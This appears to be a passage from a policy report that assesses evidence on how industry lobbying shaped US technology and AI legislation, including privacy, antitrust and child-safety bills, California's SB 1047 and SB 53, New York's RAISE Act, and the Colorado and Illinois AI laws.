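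A lobbyist who loses business when a senator retires still knows how Congress works, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection to that senator. The researchers think this counts against theories in which lobbyists mainly supply expertise, including Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free help for allies. It doesn't refute that account, because a lobbyist who specialised in helping one allied senator would also lose business when that senator left. The researchers also didn't show that clients got anything for their money. Clients presumably expect favourable laws, but they could be overpaying.

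Kalla and Broockman ran a randomised experiment to test whether donations affect access to Congress. CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 House offices to meet some of its members. The offices all belonged to one party, and none of the representatives had yet cosponsored the bill. The people who had agreed to attend were all constituents and campaign donors, but CREDO Action chose at random which offices to tell about the donations. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the office knew that the attendees were donors.

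Because the choice was random, shared ideology cannot explain the difference. The donors were not famous or especially rich, and Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors probably get a hearing even more easily. Mentioning donations could also have suggested that the organisation cared more than usual about the bill, and the offices might have reacted to that rather than to the money. Still, a group whose members can't afford to donate couldn't send that signal.

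The experiment involved one organisation, one party and one bill, and it measured access to policymakers. A meeting might change a representative's mind, or it might have no effect.

### Business comments on agency rules

Influence is easier to study in federal agencies than in Congress, because agencies publish a proposed rule, the comments on it and the final version. Researchers can check whether the text moved towards what a commenter wanted. Early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later research, including Yackee and Yackee's 2006 study of business comments, found more evidence of it. According to Tran and colleagues, this later work shows that agencies consider the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses and other commenters with ample resources have an outsized effect on the final text.

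Even here, it is hard to know why a rule changed. An agency may change a rule because a company pointed out a real mistake, or because it already planned to. Businesses may also lobby officials before the agency publishes a proposed rule, in which case the proposal already reflects some of their influence.

Agencies also often cite comments without acting on them. In Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, the binding text of the rule did not change in about two-thirds of the cases in which an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially ones from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to make their rules easier to defend in court. Counting an agency's mentions of a company would therefore exaggerate the company's influence.

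### The evidence on AI companies

Research on AI lobbying is newer and so far mostly describes tactics. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier literature and media reports to compile 27 patterns of "corporate capture", including lobbying, the revolving door and retaliation against whistleblowers. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. "Narrative capture", mainly claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, was among the most common.

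This is good evidence that AI companies and their allies use these tactics in public, but not that the tactics work. The list should help other researchers decide what to look for. The study did not compare the rules that companies attacked to similar ones that companies left alone, or trace changes in a law's text to a particular argument. The European Union adopted the AI Act despite complaints about red tape, and a count of news reports cannot show whether those complaints weakened it.

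The count also depends heavily on its categories. In the hypothetical example of a bill on deleting children's data, a company lobbyist correctly warned that a two-day deadline was too short. The warning improved the bill, but a journalist's report of it could be counted as portraying regulation as excessive. Another of the most common categories, "elusion of law", covers violations and contentious readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. These may be serious, but most are not attempts to influence new legislation.

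In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers acknowledge that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens, though they think the attempts hint at it. This is the study's main limitation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study helps show that companies sought to influence policy, but it does not establish whether policy moved away from the public interest or whether the companies caused the move.

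Tran and colleagues studied public comments on AI, a channel of influence that news reports often ignore. They found that, among comments of equal length, those from universities contained about 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups about 2.3 times as many.

But trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as much as individual companies did, and more than three times as many legal sources. The researchers suggest that companies describe their own views and leave the law to their associations. If so, industry as a whole supplies more evidence than the figures for companies imply. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, although the researchers had expected them to. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, only 10 of which were businesses.

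The study did not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule. An agency may ignore a university's forty citations and adopt a company's unsupported suggestion, or do the reverse.

### What the studies imply for a particular bill

A large lobbying budget is weak evidence of influence. If Kang is roughly right, a company with billions of dollars at stake should spend heavily even when it expects to change a bill's chances by only a fraction of a percentage point. The AI industry's spending therefore shows mainly how much it thinks it could gain or lose. A bill's failure is not much better as evidence, because most proposals fail. Policy stayed the same on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, and Congress enacted only 8 percent of the energy policies Kang studied.

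The studies more firmly support the narrower claims that money and connections help people get a hearing and that the side defending the current law has an advantage. Companies that oppose a technology bill often have money and connections as well as this advantage, so their lobbying may plausibly delay or block a bill sometimes. It is not known how often those bills would have failed anyway.

Researchers have the least evidence on whether lobbying weakens bills. Gilens and Page left out cases in which policy changed only partly, and Kang's method treats a strong and a weak version of a proposal as the same policy. Baumgartner and colleagues separated modest changes from significant ones, but a modest change can result from lobbying, ordinary compromise or a lack of funds. If a company persuaded a committee to replace a duty of care with a reporting requirement, these datasets would barely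 show it. To detect such a change and trace it to lobbying, researchers have to compare drafts of the bill and establish who asked for each change.

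## What happened to the main US technology bills before AI?

Three privacy bills have dominated the debate in Congress since 2022. The first two would have let injured people sue companies, and the third, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would not. Business lobbyists had asked for that change, but many Republicans wanted it anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered. The effect of lobbying on most other well-known technology bills is hard to judge for the same reason.

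### Federal privacy law

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have allowed companies to collect or use personal data only as far as was reasonably necessary to provide a service the customer had requested, or for one of seventeen listed purposes (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152*, 2022). As a compromise between the parties, the bill would have let individuals sue companies for violations starting two years after enactment, as Democrats wanted, and overridden most state privacy laws, with sixteen categories of exceptions, as Republicans wanted. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022.

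Data brokers, which trade in personal information mostly collected by others, wanted a weaker privacy bill. Techdirt's *Data Broker Lobbyists Descend On DC Pushing Loopholes In New Privacy Law* (2022), a blog post openly hostile to the brokers, quotes Politico's report that three of them were seeking more exemptions and a ban on stricter state laws. The House text already exempted "de-identified" data. Techdirt counts that as a win for the brokers, though many privacy laws contain a similar exemption.

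The most effective opponents, however, were public officials in California. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* describes how the state's privacy agency and a campaign group mobilised the governor, the attorney general and others to contact Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker and a Californian. They objected that the bill would override California's own privacy act. Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022) reports that Pelosi withheld her support in September, saying Governor Gavin Newsom and others had told her the bill didn't guarantee the same protections. The House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had also criticised the bill because she thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

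California's officials may have been wrong about the bill's merits. Three advocacy groups compared it with California's act on 25 points and judged the bill stronger on 14 and weaker on two. The groups favoured the bill, so their scoring isn't neutral, but 48 public interest groups also urged Pelosi to move it forward. Companies stayed free of a federal privacy law mainly because supporters of strong privacy rules disagreed about how to get them.

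Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. This version would have let people sue as soon as it took effect. Microsoft welcomed the draft, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, objected to the private suits, the limits on preemption and the rules on algorithms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). By late June, the sponsors had removed the civil rights protections and the right to opt out of certain algorithmic decisions. On June 27, just before the committee was due to debate the bill, a staff member announced that the session was cancelled.

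Accounts of the cancellation differ:

- Axios' *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024) pointed to attacks from House leaders and industry.
- The law firm Akin Gump, in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, pointed to Republican opposition to private suits.
- TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* credited civil liberties groups, more than 50 of which had asked the committee to wait and restore the civil rights provisions.

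The most detailed account is *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals whose reporter was in the room. It cites a report that the top two House Republicans, Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise, had met the committee's Republicans the evening before without inviting Rodgers, and that Scalise had explained his objections to the bill. Johnson and Scalise are therefore the most likely immediate cause of the cancellation, though how much lobbyists influenced them is unknown.

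The Chamber was pleased, and in *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right* (2024) it asked for a federal law resembling those of Texas and Virginia. The SECURE Data Act of April 2026 is close to that request. It has no private right of action and lets companies collect data for whatever purposes they disclose. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complains in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (2026) that the bill follows weak state laws such as Virginia's and would block any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The law firm DLA Piper, which has represented an industry coalition on state privacy bills, also traces the bill to Virginia's model in *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026).

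The Chamber got most of what it wanted, but the best explanation other than lobbying is partisan. Committee Republicans had published a draft in November 2021 that also preempted state law and barred private suits. In 2022 and 2024 the committee's Republican leaders gave up part of that position to win Democratic support, and in 2026 Republicans wrote a bill on their own. At a subcommittee hearing that June, described in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Republicans argued that laws in 22 states confused businesses and left other Americans unprotected. Democrats replied that the bill would, for example, stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step.

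### The antitrust bill that never got a vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. It would have barred Amazon, for instance, from unfairly ranking its own batteries above a rival's. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in October 2021, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022.

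The companies and their trade associations paid for a large advertising campaign against the bill, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, telephoned senators. Before the committee vote, the sponsors clarified that companies could still offer subscription services such as Amazon Prime, a point on which Amazon had attacked the bill. Not all the amendments favoured the industry, as the sponsors also widened the bill to cover TikTok.

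Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, never scheduled a floor vote. The sponsors said they had the 60 votes needed, but Schumer reportedly told donors they didn't. Four Democratic senators feared that the ban on discrimination would let state officials sue platforms for removing hate speech or misinformation, and asked for an amendment. California's two senators, also Democrats, voted for the bill in committee but complained that it singled out a few companies, several of them Californian. The lobbying probably made these doubts harder to ignore. Without a vote, nobody can tell whether Schumer was protecting the companies or didn't want to use floor time on a bill that would lose.

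Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced the bill in 2023, and it lapsed without a floor vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes similar duties.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. Its strongest provision was a duty of care covering harms to children such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

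Early in 2024, the sponsors had taken away state attorneys general's power to enforce that duty. Companies generally like having fewer enforcers, but this amendment responded to LGBTQ groups, which feared that conservative attorneys general would use the law to suppress material about gay and transgender people. Several of the groups then dropped their opposition. Anyone who compared only the drafts might have blamed the industry.

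A House committee narrowed the duty in September 2024, and Speaker Johnson never brought the bill to the floor, citing free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, opposed the bill. So did the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which have long opposed laws they think restrict online speech. Microsoft, Snap and X backed the bill.

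The House finally passed the KIDS Act in June 2026, by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill, which includes a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, requires platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" against certain harms but has no duty of care. Some late changes had strengthened it. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to support the bill after its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, accepted privacy protections for minors and changed the preemption clause to set only a minimum standard, so that states could keep or pass a duty of care. The sponsors also deleted a clause that would have let platforms consider technical feasibility when writing their policies.

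Senators who supported the duty of care objected to the revised House text. Richard Blumenthal, a sponsor of the Senate bill, called it "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Civil liberties groups thought even the House bill went too far. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, McKinney (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the package "seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging". The First Amendment objection to a duty of care is a serious alternative to lobbying as an explanation for why the bill was weakened.

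A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) also shows Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at the Capitol in March 2026 after a meeting in the office of the Senate majority leader, John Thune. This is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what they discussed. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate bill in August, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). This bill and the SECURE Data Act will each lapse unless both chambers pass the same text before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

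### Three state laws

#### Virginia's privacy act

Virginia's privacy act of 2021 offers the clearest evidence of industry drafting. *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that the act's chief sponsor, state senator Dave Marsden, said an Amazon lobbyist had written the first draft. The act has no private right of action, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. Marsden's outside experts came from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that takes money from Amazon, Google and other technology companies. He considered the forum neutral, and it said that large technology companies supplied only a small part of its funding and that donors did not set its agenda.

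*Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Issue One, adds that Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. This is weaker evidence than Marsden's admission, because Amazon was also building its second headquarters in the state, which could explain the increase.

The Virginia bill, however, was weak from the start rather than weakened later. Marsden defended the arrangement by saying that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything". If he was right, the alternative in 2021 may have been no privacy law at all. Amazon's intent and its effect on the text are both clear by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It is less clear whether Virginians would have been better off waiting for a stronger law that might never have passed.

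The draft mattered more once it became a model for other states. Feathers and Ng found that trade associations urged them to copy Virginia. They also counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for large technology companies and two of their associations in 31 states that were considering privacy bills. In Utah, a lawyer for technology companies sent a senator suggested wording, which the senator introduced as a bill. But Feathers and Ng concluded that weak disclosure laws made the effect of this lobbying "impossible to quantify".

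Bills could fail even with industry help. In Washington state in 2019, Microsoft's president phoned legislators to support a privacy bill, and one of the company's policy directors crossed out parts of the final draft that he disliked, according to Zeng and colleagues. Legislators left out the private right of action that the attorney general's office had wanted. The bill still failed, as did later versions, amid opposition from local privacy and consumer groups.

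#### New York's right-to-repair law

New York's legislature passed the Digital Fair Repair Act by overwhelming majorities in June 2022. The act required makers of electronic devices to give owners and independent repair shops the parts, tools and manuals they gave their own repairers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after securing changes. The final law exempted devices made before July 2023 and devices sold only to businesses or governments. It also let manufacturers withhold passcodes for security locks and, where repairs might cause injury, sell whole assemblies instead of single components.

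Researchers have the drafts of this bill. Repair.org, an advocacy group, gave the news site Grist documents showing that many of Hochul's changes were identical to ones proposed by TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google. Hochul said that the changes addressed risks to safety and security. That is a reasonable motive for withholding passcodes, which thieves could misuse, but it doesn't explain why the law should exclude every device already on sale. The legislature had voted for the stronger text almost unanimously, so this is the best-documented case of weakening among the well-known bills. It also depended on one person's power to block the bill, because the sponsors accepted the changes to avoid a probable veto.

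#### California's privacy act

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, hurried California into passing its 2018 privacy act by sponsoring a ballot initiative. He had collected enough signatures to put the initiative to voters, and it would have let consumers sue over any violation. Legislators instead offered a statute that allowed private suits only over data breaches, and passed it unanimously on the last day he could withdraw the initiative.

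The act was weaker than the initiative, and companies preferred it partly because a legislature can amend an ordinary statute more easily than a law that voters have approved. But Mactaggart accepted the trade freely, so it looks more like a compromise than capture. He then used the threat of an initiative again, and in 2020 voters approved a second one, which strengthened the act, limited the legislature's power to weaken it and created the privacy agency that later campaigned against the federal bill.

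### When lobbying failed, or companies stopped resisting

The film and music industries and the Chamber of Commerce supported the Stop Online Piracy Act and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act. The bills' strongest provision would have let courts order internet providers to block foreign websites that hosted pirated material. A Senate committee approved the PROTECT IP Act unanimously in May 2011, and the bills looked likely to pass.

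Google, Facebook and other internet companies opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act, and engineers warned that the bills' method of blocking websites would undermine a security system for internet addresses. The sponsors backed away from the blocking provisions in mid-January 2012. On January 18, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest, and millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Two days later, congressional leaders postponed both bills, and Congress never took them up again.

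The public and its rich allies both contributed to this result, which people often cite as a victory of the public over lobbyists. Websites with enormous audiences told protesters what was at stake and whom to call, which overcame Olson's problem of organising a large group. Google put a petition on its home page, which it would do for few privacy or antitrust bills.

FOSTA, a 2018 law, made websites liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking and created a new crime of running a site to promote prostitution. It narrowed the legal immunity that platforms regard as essential, and the Internet Association, then their main trade group, at first opposed the Senate's bill. The association began supporting the bill in November 2017, after senators reworded the definition of knowing assistance. The House then passed the law by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

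FOSTA is therefore only a partial counterexample. Companies won a clarification but lost on the principle, when reports of Russian interference on their platforms had already damaged their reputation. Victims also kept the ability to sue. The law's later record suggests that legislation should not be judged by whether it survives lobbying. Sex workers said the law took away safer ways to find and screen clients, and by early 2021 federal auditors could identify only one prosecution under the new offence.

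In 2024 TikTok lobbied hard but failed to stop a law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0, two days after its introduction. TikTok sent users messages urging them to call Congress, but the many calls seem to have hardened support for the bill. The Senate wanted a longer deadline for the sale, so the sponsors extended it from about six months to nine, with a possible three more. The law then passed as part of a foreign aid package, by 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

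ByteDance was an unusually weak opponent of the bill. Legislators had heard classified briefings on the risk from China, and TikTok's American competitors stood to gain if it disappeared. President Trump weakened the law after it passed by repeatedly delaying enforcement, starting in January 2025. ByteDance transferred control of the US business to a joint venture a year later.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and the House passed the same text by 409 votes to 2. Meta, Google and other large platforms supported it. Civil liberties groups warned that people would send false requests to remove lawful material, but Congress did not change the bill in response.

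### The cases compared

| Case | Provision in dispute | Outcome | Evidence of industry influence | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Preemption, private suits | Committee 53–2 in 2022; no floor vote | Data brokers sought exemptions | California defended its own law |
| American Privacy Rights Act | Private suits, civil rights | Sponsors cut it in 2024; no full committee vote | Chamber of Commerce opposed key provisions | House Republican leaders' own objections |
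| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Ban on favouring own products | Committee 16–6 in 2022; no floor vote | Advertising, calls from executives | Too few votes; fears about content moderation |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Duty of care | Senate 91–3 in 2024; House 267–117 in 2026 without the duty | Trade association opposed it | First Amendment objections |
| Virginia privacy act | Private suits | Became law in 2021 without them | Amazon lobbyist wrote first draft | No competing draft |
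| New York repair law | Access to parts and tools | Governor narrowed it at signing in 2022 | Many changes matched TechNet's | Safety and security concerns |
| California privacy act | Private suits | Unanimous in 2018; suits only over data breaches | Companies preferred it to the initiative | A bargain that the initiative's backer accepted |
| SOPA and PIPA | Blocking of websites | Leaders shelved both in 2012 | Industries lobbied on both sides | Public protest, engineers' warnings |
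| FOSTA | Platforms' liability | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 in 2018 | Trade group won a change of wording | Sympathy for trafficking victims |
| TikTok law | Forced sale | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 in 2024 | TikTok's lobbying failed | National security concerns |
| Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours | Senate unanimous, House 409–2 in 2025 | Large platforms supported it | Wide agreement about the harm |

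The TikTok law and the Take It Down Act passed with their main provisions intact, and FOSTA passed with its main provisions nearly intact. Each dealt with a harm that a legislator could describe in a sentence. None required the large American platforms to change how they make most of their money, and in each case the industry was split, supportive or pleased that the law would hurt a competitor. The privacy and antitrust bills would have cost those companies a lot, in ways that few voters follow.

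The Kids Online Safety Act doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, several technology companies supported it and 91 senators voted for it, but the House would not accept its duty of care. The Take It Down Act covers a defined category of images, whereas a duty of care covers the design of feeds and notifications, which brings in the most revenue for the companies and raises the strongest free speech objections. Comparing the two bills therefore can't separate the effect of lobbying from that of constitutional doubt.

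### Famous bills are a biased sample

These bills are famous because something dramatic happened to them, so they are a poor guide to how often lobbying works. Suppose lobbyists decide the fate of 10 out of 200 technology bills, and journalists investigate all 10 but only 10 of the other 190. Lobbying will then appear decisive in half of the publicized cases, although it decided 5 percent of the total. The famous bills are also unusual because three of the federal ones in the table became law, while Congress enacts only a few percent of the bills its members introduce.

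The bias can also hide influence. Grist could compare New York's drafts because an advocacy group had obtained them, and Virginia's sponsor was frank about who had written his bill. If a lobbyist quietly narrows a definition in an obscure bill on data storage, reporters are unlikely to notice. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling issues instead of choosing well-known ones, but they didn't track individual clauses. Researchers could combine the two methods by choosing technology bills at random and comparing every draft of each.

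## How did state AI safety bills change on the way to becoming law?

The first frontier AI bills that legislators passed in California and New York would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Neither governor accepted that rule. The laws that followed mainly require developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Several drafts and some of the letters in which companies asked for changes are public, so readers can compare them clause by clause.

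### SB 1047: amended, passed and vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in early 2024. The March version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, and models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone kill many people with a biological weapon or cause $500 million of damage in a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer would have had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury.

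A developer that couldn't rule this out would have to secure the model, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety plan. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review yearly certifications. Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024).

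In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to hold developers liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, instead of judging the content of plans in advance. Wiener amended the bill on August 15.

| Anthropic's request in July | Text after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
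| Limit enforcement before any harm | Fines only for harm or imminent risk; court orders still possible earlier |
| Make the quality of a safety plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Delete a rule requiring uniform prices | Adopted |
| Delete identity checks on cloud computing customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Rejected |
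| Narrow whistleblower protection | Narrowed for contractors only |

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but it wasn't certain.

Anthropic probably influenced the bill, but others also asked for changes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credits conversations with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present the changes as friendly. Still, some changes made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their safety plans and allowing the state to fine auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. The amendments also kept the central duty but softened it, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable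 care", the usual standard in negligence law.

The amendments did not satisfy most of the industry. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and said it preferred federal regulation. Local News Matters quotes letters in which Meta said the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and more than 130 start-up founders said its vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would weaken America's lead, and the National Venture Capital Association (2024) asked Newsom to veto it. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company, including Anthropic, either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, although members don't always share their trade group's position. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI supported the bill.

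Some opponents objected on principle. The R Street Institute letter *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated model development.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on more evidence.

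Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement published by his office that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Newsom's first reason also looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later he signed a law that concentrates on the largest models too. He could reply that a disclosure law needs less evidence to justify it than a duty of care does. The group he chose to gather that evidence was led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill and whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. Lobbying may well have persuaded Newsom, but he also wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a governor could worry about losing them even if nobody lobbied him.

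### SB 53: disclosure without a duty of care

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a "frontier model", but its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The law lets them choose what the framework contains, but they can be fined for not following their own framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident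 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. SB 1047 would have protected a wider group of workers.

SB 53 has no duty of care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no checks on cloud customers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold. However, the attorney general can seek that fine before anyone is hurt, which the amended SB 1047 would mostly not have allowed.

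The bill narrowed further in the legislature. The San Francisco Public Press reported that an earlier version required outside audits. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee set the revenue threshold at $100 million and added a requirement that companies disclose whether they could shut down their models. The final law does not require audits and sets the threshold at $500 million.

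In 2024, Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety plan, face penalties for dishonesty about it, and be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. California's SB 53 closely resembles the first two parts but omits the third, so it requires less of developers on liability than Anthropic had said it would accept. Anthropic had warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare weak safety practices while facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 adds a modest fine to that incentive, but a company can still write a weak plan and follow it.

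### New York's governor rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul could still get the bill changed after the vote, because New York governors can offer to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass "chapter amendments" the following year. Hochul has done this with about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState. She had also narrowed the right-to-repair law before signing it.

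New York Governor Kathy Hochul's opening offer on the RAISE Act copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, City & State (2025) reported. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. The legislators won back some of their text, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the settlement created an office to oversee developers. But it removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

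Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. She justified the amendments by saying the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but it doesn't explain why fines for breaking the more specific rules should be 90 percent lower. A better argument for the change is that matching California's law makes compliance simpler for companies.

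Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. City & State likewise describes California's SB 53 as the result of changes that powerful AI developers had sought. If that is right, companies' influence in California also weakened New York's law, because Hochul started from California's text.

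### Colorado repeals its act before it takes effect

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was about discrimination instead of disasters. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Developers of these systems, and the businesses using them, had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the systems' impact every year. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but never did:

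- In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on changes in a special session and postponed the act to June 30, 2026, according to HR Dive.
- In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it. xAI had challenged the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Department of Justice had intervened on the company's side, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains.
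- In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a bill that drew on the recommendations of a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis.

Colorado's replacement for its AI Act removes the duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps disclosures to consumers, explanations after an unfavourable decision, and rights to correct data and obtain human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The privacy group EPIC objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use the AI systems it regulates.

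The new act takes effect in January 2027, and the attorney general must write rules before then. LawFuel reported around the time of the signing that a court stay still applied to the attorney general's action.

Industry opposition only partly explains the repeal. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also points to scrutiny from the federal government and from Polis, who thought the act too broad. By May 2026 legislators were choosing between a narrower law and one that a court had already stopped the state from enforcing. They had also been trying to amend the act for two years, which gave its opponents several more chances to weaken it after it passed.

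### Illinois keeps its audits

Illinois, by contrast, added a requirement. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, copies most of the Californian model but also makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to AnIntent, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

Companies influenced this bill as well. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets. Those changes appear to fix problems in the bill, but legislators also made clearer concessions to the industry by delaying the audits until 2028 and specifying that the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

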